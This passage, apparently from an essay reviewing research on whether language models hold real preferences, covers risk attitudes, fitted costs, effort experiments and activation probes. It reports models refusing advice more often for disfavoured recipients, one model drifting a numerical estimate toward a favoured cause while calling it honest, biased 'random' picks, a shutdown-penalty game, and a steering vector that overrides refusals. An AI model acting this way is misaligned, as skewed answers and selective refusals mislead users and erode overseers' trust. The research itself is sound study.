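where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and β is higher for an agent that dislikes risk more. All 12 models had a positive β, between about 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 10% and 30%. The riskier one has the higher V if β is below 0.0057. With a β of 0.007, GPT-4o would favor the safer portfolio, while Qwen 3 (14B), with 0.003, would favor the riskier one. Someone who lets a model invest for her without specifying how much risk to take could get quite different results from different companies' models.

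### Separating preferences from beliefs

The portfolio menus include the expected returns and risks, so the models don't have to estimate them. In most decisions, models do have to estimate the likely outcomes, so the argument from belief applies. A model may diagnose an illness because it assigns the illness a high probability, or because it assigns a low probability but treats a missed diagnosis as much worse than a false alarm.

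Yamin, Tang and colleagues dealt with this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) by asking for beliefs separately. They gave four models information about patients in four diagnostic tasks, such as detecting diabetes or structural heart disease. In one conversation, each model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers then found the penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained the model's decisions, given its probability estimates.

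Suppose the losses are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. At a probability of 30%, diagnosing the condition has an expected loss of 0.7 and ruling it out an expected loss of 1.2, so deferring is best. The model should rule the condition out below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. If it diagnosed patients at 30%, its losses would have to be different.

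Yamin and colleagues also asked the models what costs they would use. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the best decision under the costs it reported and under the fitted costs. For the last column, the researchers included the true probability in the prompt and refitted the costs.

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, true probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
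| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The reported costs clearly describe the models' decisions poorly. But the fitted costs had an advantage, because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some tasks, which a near-zero cost of deferring easily explains.

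The last column also bears on whether beliefs and preferences are separate states. Giving the models better probabilities changed their fitted costs, and the models behaved as if the cost of deferring had risen. If beliefs and preferences were separate, only the models' beliefs should have changed. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much each model would gain from the true probabilities if its costs stayed the same. Their predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual gains. When they let the costs change too, the correlation was 0.75.

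Instructions about costs came closer to having the intended effect. When the researchers specified costs in the prompt, the fitted costs usually moved in the right direction but often undershot or overshot the target. The change in fitted costs, with beliefs held fixed, predicted the actual gains well, with a correlation of 0.91.

A mentalist could say that the models have preferences about diagnoses, but mentioning a probability changes those preferences. Alternatively, a model may follow a habit of caution when it is given only a description of a patient, and start weighing consequences only when the prompt includes a number. Yamin and colleagues don't try to decide between such explanations, and say that their method describes behavior, not the mechanism behind it.

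### Training a model to have a utility function

Researchers can also train a model toward a chosen utility function and see whether their methods recover it. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B, whose original β was about 0.009. They trained one copy toward a β of 0.0001, which is close to ignoring risk, and another toward 0.0045. On portfolio menus not used in training, the fitted values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both miss their targets by more than the margins of error implied by the reported standard errors, but they are close enough to show that the method can find a risk attitude known to be there. Training also nearly removed the preference for one label over another when the portfolios were identical.

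Andrews proposes a more general approach: training models to satisfy the axioms without choosing a utility function for them. Developers would generate artificial problems, collect the model's answers, calculate how far those answers are from fitting any utility function, and use the result as a penalty in training. They would not need correct answers or human ratings.

For choices of goods at different prices, the penalty is 1 minus Afriat's efficiency index, so the customer who bought rice and beans would have a penalty of 0.2. For probabilities, it is the largest sure profit from betting against the model, per dollar staked. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5. It would pay 35 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents if it rains, and 25 cents for one worth 50 cents if it doesn't. It would spend 60 cents and get back 50 whatever the weather, so the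 penalty is 0.1. A third penalty, for investments whose returns depend on uncertain events, tests whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function can explain all of the model's choices.

To apply these penalties, developers have to decide which answers should agree. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of problems, such as a weather forecaster, because there is no clear reason why its answers in different roles should be consistent. He would count it as a violation if rewording a problem changed the model's choice. He is in effect stipulating that rewording a problem does not change its options, and that each role is one agent. A model could satisfy every axiom as a forecaster and as a shopper and still have no single utility function that covered both roles.

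Andrews stresses that a model could pass every test and still have terrible goals. It could also pass without weighing anything. If it spent its whole budget on rice whatever the prices, its choices would fit a utility function that gives beans almost no value, and its penalty would be zero.

Training of this kind would change what we can infer from a good fit. If an ordinary model chooses consistently among hundreds of unrelated outcomes, this is some evidence that the same thing in the model produces all the choices, since the consistency would otherwise be a strange coincidence. If developers trained the model to be consistent, the training already explains the consistency. The model might have acquired a ranking that it uses everywhere, or it might have learned to recognize the test problems and answer those carefully. A behaviorist has no reason to consider a trained utility less genuine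 if it describes what the model would choose. But she too needs to know which choices it describes, and Buchanan and Foster checked their trained models on menus of the same form as those in training, which doesn't show whether the utility describes other kinds of choices.

Mazeika and colleagues provide a small test of how far a trained utility extends. They used one language model to simulate an assembly of American citizens with profiles from census data, then trained another, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer forced-choice questions as the assembly would. On questions outside the training set, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But when it answered open-ended questions, it named the option with the highest fitted utility only 30% of the time, down from 36.6% before the training.

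## Whether fitted utilities correspond to anything that drives behavior

Suppose someone says she would rather save 60 giant pandas than one cockroach. A mentalist thinks a mental state helped cause this answer and expects the same state to affect her other behavior. The mentalist would expect her to give more to a panda charity than to a cockroach charity, and to sell more raffle tickets when the money goes to pandas. If that state changed, her answer and her ticket sales should change together.

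The behaviorist reading makes neither prediction. If her preference is only a pattern in her answers, a behaviorist can use it to predict more answers of the same kind, but could predict her ticket sales only from experience with other people. The mentalist's predictions also depend on her beliefs, since she might love pandas but sell no tickets because she doubts the money will reach them.

### Rewards for good work

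Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the first prediction on seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They had each model choose between outcomes in four domains. The outcomes were saving a certain number of people of some religion in one domain, people of some nationality in another, and animals of some species in a third. In the fourth, they were political policies. Zhou and Ackerman fitted separate utilities for each model in each domain, using the same kind of random utility model as Mazeika and colleagues. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and were almost always higher for saving more members of a group than for saving fewer.

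The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and what a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one text for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, ranked saving 60 giant pandas near the top and saving one cockroach near the bottom. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority decided which was better or declared a tie.

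Texts written for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie, so the judges often saw no difference in quality.

A result like this means little if nothing could have changed the quality of the texts, or if the judges could not have noticed a change. Zhou and Ackerman therefore made several other comparisons.

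| First text | Second text | Share won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to try hard | Not told to try hard | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| High-ranked outcome | Standard good outcome | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

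The researchers tested the effect of telling a model to try hard or that it was world-class. They promised the standard good outcome, funding for health care at a children's hospital, in both prompts, so only the added words differed. Telling the models to try hard made their incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while promising a high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one added fewer than two words.

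### Why the rewards made no difference

The same models wrote better texts when told to try hard, so the explanation can't simply be that they were already doing their best. High-ranked outcomes also failed to produce better texts than the standard prompt, even though that prompt left plenty of room for improvement.

But telling a model to try hard may work by indicating what the user wants. If a prompt says a competition is extremely important, the model might infer that the user would like something longer and more polished. Training may have taught models to write as well as the instructions seem to require, whatever is at stake. Models could then do better when told to try hard without any tendency to do better for the sake of an outcome.

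Another possibility is that the models have the preferences, but the promised rewards didn't motivate them. A model that thought the sponsor was fictional would have no reason to write a better essay to help pandas, however much it preferred that they survive. The fitted utilities don't show whether the models believed the sponsor was real. The prompts also included instructions not to mention the competition and to focus solely on the topic, which a model might have understood as a request to ignore the reward.

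The harmful outcomes are evidence against this explanation. The models wrote worse texts for them, and the grant abstracts won only 29.9% of decided comparisons, although the prompts used the same competition. So what the sponsor would fund did sometimes affect the models' writing. However, Zhou and Ackerman picked outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Some prompts led to refusals, which the researchers removed, and a worse text might be a partial refusal. Harmful requests could trigger such refusals out of habit, without the models comparing consequences.

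The harmful outcomes also did not come from the models' fitted rankings. Many of the low-ranked outcomes in the main experiment were still good, such as saving one person from a terminal illness. A model might put less effort into a bad cause without putting more into an excellent cause than into a fairly good one. But the models wrote no better when promised that 1,000 people would be saved than in a competition with nothing at stake, so they apparently did not work harder for good causes either.

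Larger differences in utility did not reliably come with higher win rates. The win rate was highest, at 57.3%, in the tenth of pairs with the largest differences, but it did not rise steadily across the other pairs. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

The remaining explanation is that the utilities describe only how these models answer questions about outcomes, and that the models have no underlying motivation to bring those outcomes about. Zhou and Ackerman favor this explanation, and it fits their results on writing quality best. It is less clear how far the explanation extends to other behavior or to stronger models, since they could not afford to test the latest ones. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that even in people, broad personality traits predict specific behaviors weakly, while an intention to do a specific thing predicts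 it much better. A model's ranking of world events may likewise predict poorly how well it translates Chinese.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

An earlier paper, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that models' preferences carry over to some other tasks. It measured how five frontier models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. Rankings based on choices between pairs had correlations of about 0.91 with rankings the models gave directly. When asked in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should give money to, each model gave advice that closely matched its own ranking, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, they also gave more to those they preferred.

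The two tasks use similar questions, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" The request for advice also described the decision as subjective, and Slama and colleagues note that this may have given the models implicit permission to use their own preferences. A behaviorist could count the answers to both questions as a single pattern.

The refusals are more surprising, since nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. When three of the models refused to advise on the recipients they ranked highest, they nearly always said the decision was personal, but they gave this reason in only 51% to 61% of refusals involving the recipients they ranked lowest.

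Even so, the preferences may not have caused the refusals. A model that has learned to be wary of controversy might rank a controversial recipient low and also hesitate to give advice about it. In that case, wariness would cause both the low ranking and the hesitation.

Slama and colleagues also tested whether models work better for recipients they prefer, which is closer to Zhou and Ackerman's question. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the user would donate the prize money for correct answers. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, but accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, including cybersecurity challenges, although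 they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

They suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences when a user needs a task done. The preferences might also be associations learned from training data, which produce consistent rankings without giving the model a goal. They think learned associations are the more likely source of their results, partly because they kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. The distinction matters for safety because a suppressed preference could reappear when the model is less focused on helping.

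### Games and general principles

Games provide a different kind of test, because a player has to trade one thing for another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers to questions, then uses those preferences to predict the models' choices in the last round of several games. Nothing follows the last round, so a failed prediction can't be due to how far ahead a model plans. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with. Errors about the other player's payoff and environmental outcomes varied with the game and the model.

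Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used a game in which a model tries to earn points but receives a penalty, such as being shut down, if it earns the maximum. If a model prefers to keep running, it should give up some points to avoid shutdown, and fewer to avoid a trivial penalty. According to Slama and colleagues, most of the models tested lacked a unified preference structure. Wang and colleagues classify these as stated preferences because the models don't face the consequences. The game therefore shows that the models' responses to imagined penalties were not very consistent, but it is weaker evidence about what they would do to avoid a real shutdown.

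*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles that models endorse with their choices in particular cases. For example, the researchers asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a self-driving car should swerve to save five pedestrians if it would hit one other person, or two. They estimated how often a model endorsed a principle and how often its choices followed that principle. The two proportions differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

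These large gaps show how much a model's answer can depend on a question's wording and details, but they are hard to interpret as conflicts between preferences. One general question was whether people value looks over money when choosing a partner. The matching case told the model to be Peter and choose between two women. Someone can think most people care more about looks and still choose the richer woman for Peter. Wang and colleagues also object that the particular cases were hypothetical, so the experiment compared two kinds of statement. It does not show whether the models would act on either.

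### Preferences that influence answers

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences affected answers that were supposed to be neutral. In one test, the user asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that a bet would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause.

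In one example, an estimate below 40 million from Claude Opus 4.6 would help the good cause. In the summary of its reasoning, the model starts at 54 million and revises to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly calling the estimate honest. The researchers inferred the model's preference for the good cause from this kind of behavior, so using the preference to explain the behavior is partly circular, an objection critics also make to revealed preference.

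Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, and in a separate conversation asked them to pick at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred. They did so even when they could use a clock to make a random choice. The measured preferences therefore predicted choices in a different task, even though the user had asked for those choices to be random.

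These results suggest that preferences affect a model's behavior mainly when it has to choose among several answers, and much less when it has to do the same task better. A mentalist could explain this by supposing that the state behind a preference acts when a model compares options. A model choosing between pandas and cockroaches is given both options, but a model writing an essay may never compare a better essay with a worse one and consider what each would lead to. Such a state would have much narrower effects than a human preference, which can also motivate someone to spend a whole afternoon selling raffle tickets.

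One exception is an exploratory experiment in which Betley and colleagues found that models tried harder to complete money transfers to recipients they favored. It would take a larger study to show whether the task, the models or the measure of effort explains the difference from Zhou and Ackerman's result.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. Their conclusion is more reassuring about how much effort a model puts into a task than about the decisions it makes. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about their experiment, reports that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than Western Europeans. If a charity asked such a model which of two applicants to help first, one from each region, that preference could affect the answer even if the model wrote equally good letters for both.

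### Decoding a preference and changing it

A preference measured in one task can predict choices in another without driving them, because both could have a common cause. To rule that out, researchers have to change the state behind the preference and see whether the choices change. Mazeika and colleagues' probes don't do this, because they only read a model's activations.

A probe may predict a model's preferences without detecting how much the model favors each task. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* explains that if a model happens to prefer math problems, a probe could predict its preferences just by detecting math. If the probe has found a representation of how much the model favors a task, its reading should change when the model's preferences change, even if the task stays the same.

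Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran this test on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations after it had read a task. They call the probe's list of weights, w, the preference vector. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The predictions remained accurate for topics left out of the training, and were better than those from a separate model that only represents what a text is about.

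The probe's scores also changed with the model's preferences. By default, the probe scored benign tasks higher than harmful ones, but when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, it scored harmful tasks higher. Predictions based only on the text of the conversation did not reverse. Telling a model that it adored cheese raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and the changes in score closely matched those in the model's choices.

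The researchers then added a multiple of w to Gemma's activations for the words describing one task, and subtracted it for the words describing the other. The probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% with a strong push against it to about 99% with an equally strong push in its favor. Using a random direction instead of w had no effect. This experiment goes further than the recordings of value neurons in monkeys, because the researchers changed the activity and saw the choices change.

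The same method produced no comparable effect in Qwen, although the probe had predicted Qwen's utilities more accurately than Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues suggest that one reason may be Qwen's design, which sends each piece of text through only some of its subnetworks. The failure therefore does not prove that Qwen makes no use of the information, but it does show that being able to read a preference from a model's activations does not guarantee being able to control its choices. Even in Gemma, the probe predicted new preferences best at a later layer than the one where changing the activations had the most effect.

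The experiment on Gemma is the best evidence here for the mentalist's second prediction, but the vector may represent something broader than preference. It also distinguishes true statements from false ones, and pushing along it can override the model's refusal of harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues cite Lu, Song and Wang (2025), who found a single direction in another model that controls choices about values, sentiment and truth. Gemma's vector might be a general signal of approval that affects much more than choices between tasks. And although a strong push along the vector can control a choice, this doesn't show how much Gemma's ordinary choices depend on it.

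The vector seems to represent what the model's current character favors, so utilities fitted to a model's default answers may not describe the model when it plays someone else. The evil character's utilities had a slightly negative correlation with those of the default assistant, yet the assistant's vector predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. Pushing along the same vector controlled the choices of all six characters tested. In open-ended conversations, pushing along it could make the evil character more evil but did not measurably make the assistant more evil.

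Researchers could combine this method with Zhou and Ackerman's by pushing Gemma's activations along the vector at the words that describe the sponsor's outcome. If Gemma then wrote better essays for outcomes that the push had made more attractive, the same state would be influencing both choice and effort. If the push changed Gemma's choices but not its essays, that would be evidence that the state acts only when the model compares options.

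### The interpretationist answer

Some philosophers think a model can have desires whatever researchers find inside it. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains its behavior well. On this view, no particular internal state has to correspond to each desire. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version they call objective interpretationism. They compare desires to tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology. They argue that the data for psychology are behavior, so desires exist if they are part of the best theory of behavior.

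This resembles Dennett's view. Unlike the behaviorist reading, it treats desires as real things that a theory can be right or wrong about. On this view, Gemma and Qwen both have desires if desires explain both models' behavior equally well, so the contrast between them does not show that only Gemma has desires.

Zhou and Ackerman's results count against some interpretationist claims about models. If GPT-5.4 mini wants to save pandas, that explains why it chooses them over a cockroach, but it also predicts that the model will write a better essay when it believes that doing so would save them. If the model instead wants to answer questions like a considerate assistant, that can explain the choice without predicting any difference between the essays. If this second theory better explains everything the model does, an interpretationist should conclude that the model doesn't want to save pandas,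 though she can still say that it wants something.

She could keep the first explanation by supposing that the desire is real but weak, but this is not very convincing. Writing a better essay would also have pleased the user, so nothing competed with the desire. Or she could suppose that the model did not believe the sponsor was real. That would explain the essays, but the original questions were at least as hypothetical, and choosing the pandas did not save any. She would have to add that the model wants to report its preferences accurately even when nothing depends on them. This is possible, since people often want the same, but each addition weakens the explanation relative to its rival.

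Predicting 94.4% of a model's choices between outcomes is not enough for an interpretationist, who also has to explain the model's advice, refusals and essays. If one ranking fitted all of this behavior, the model would meet her standard, even if researchers found no internal state that could shift the whole ranking at once. A mentalist who thinks that preferences must be causes would want to keep looking for such a state, since many separate habits could happen to fit the same ranking.
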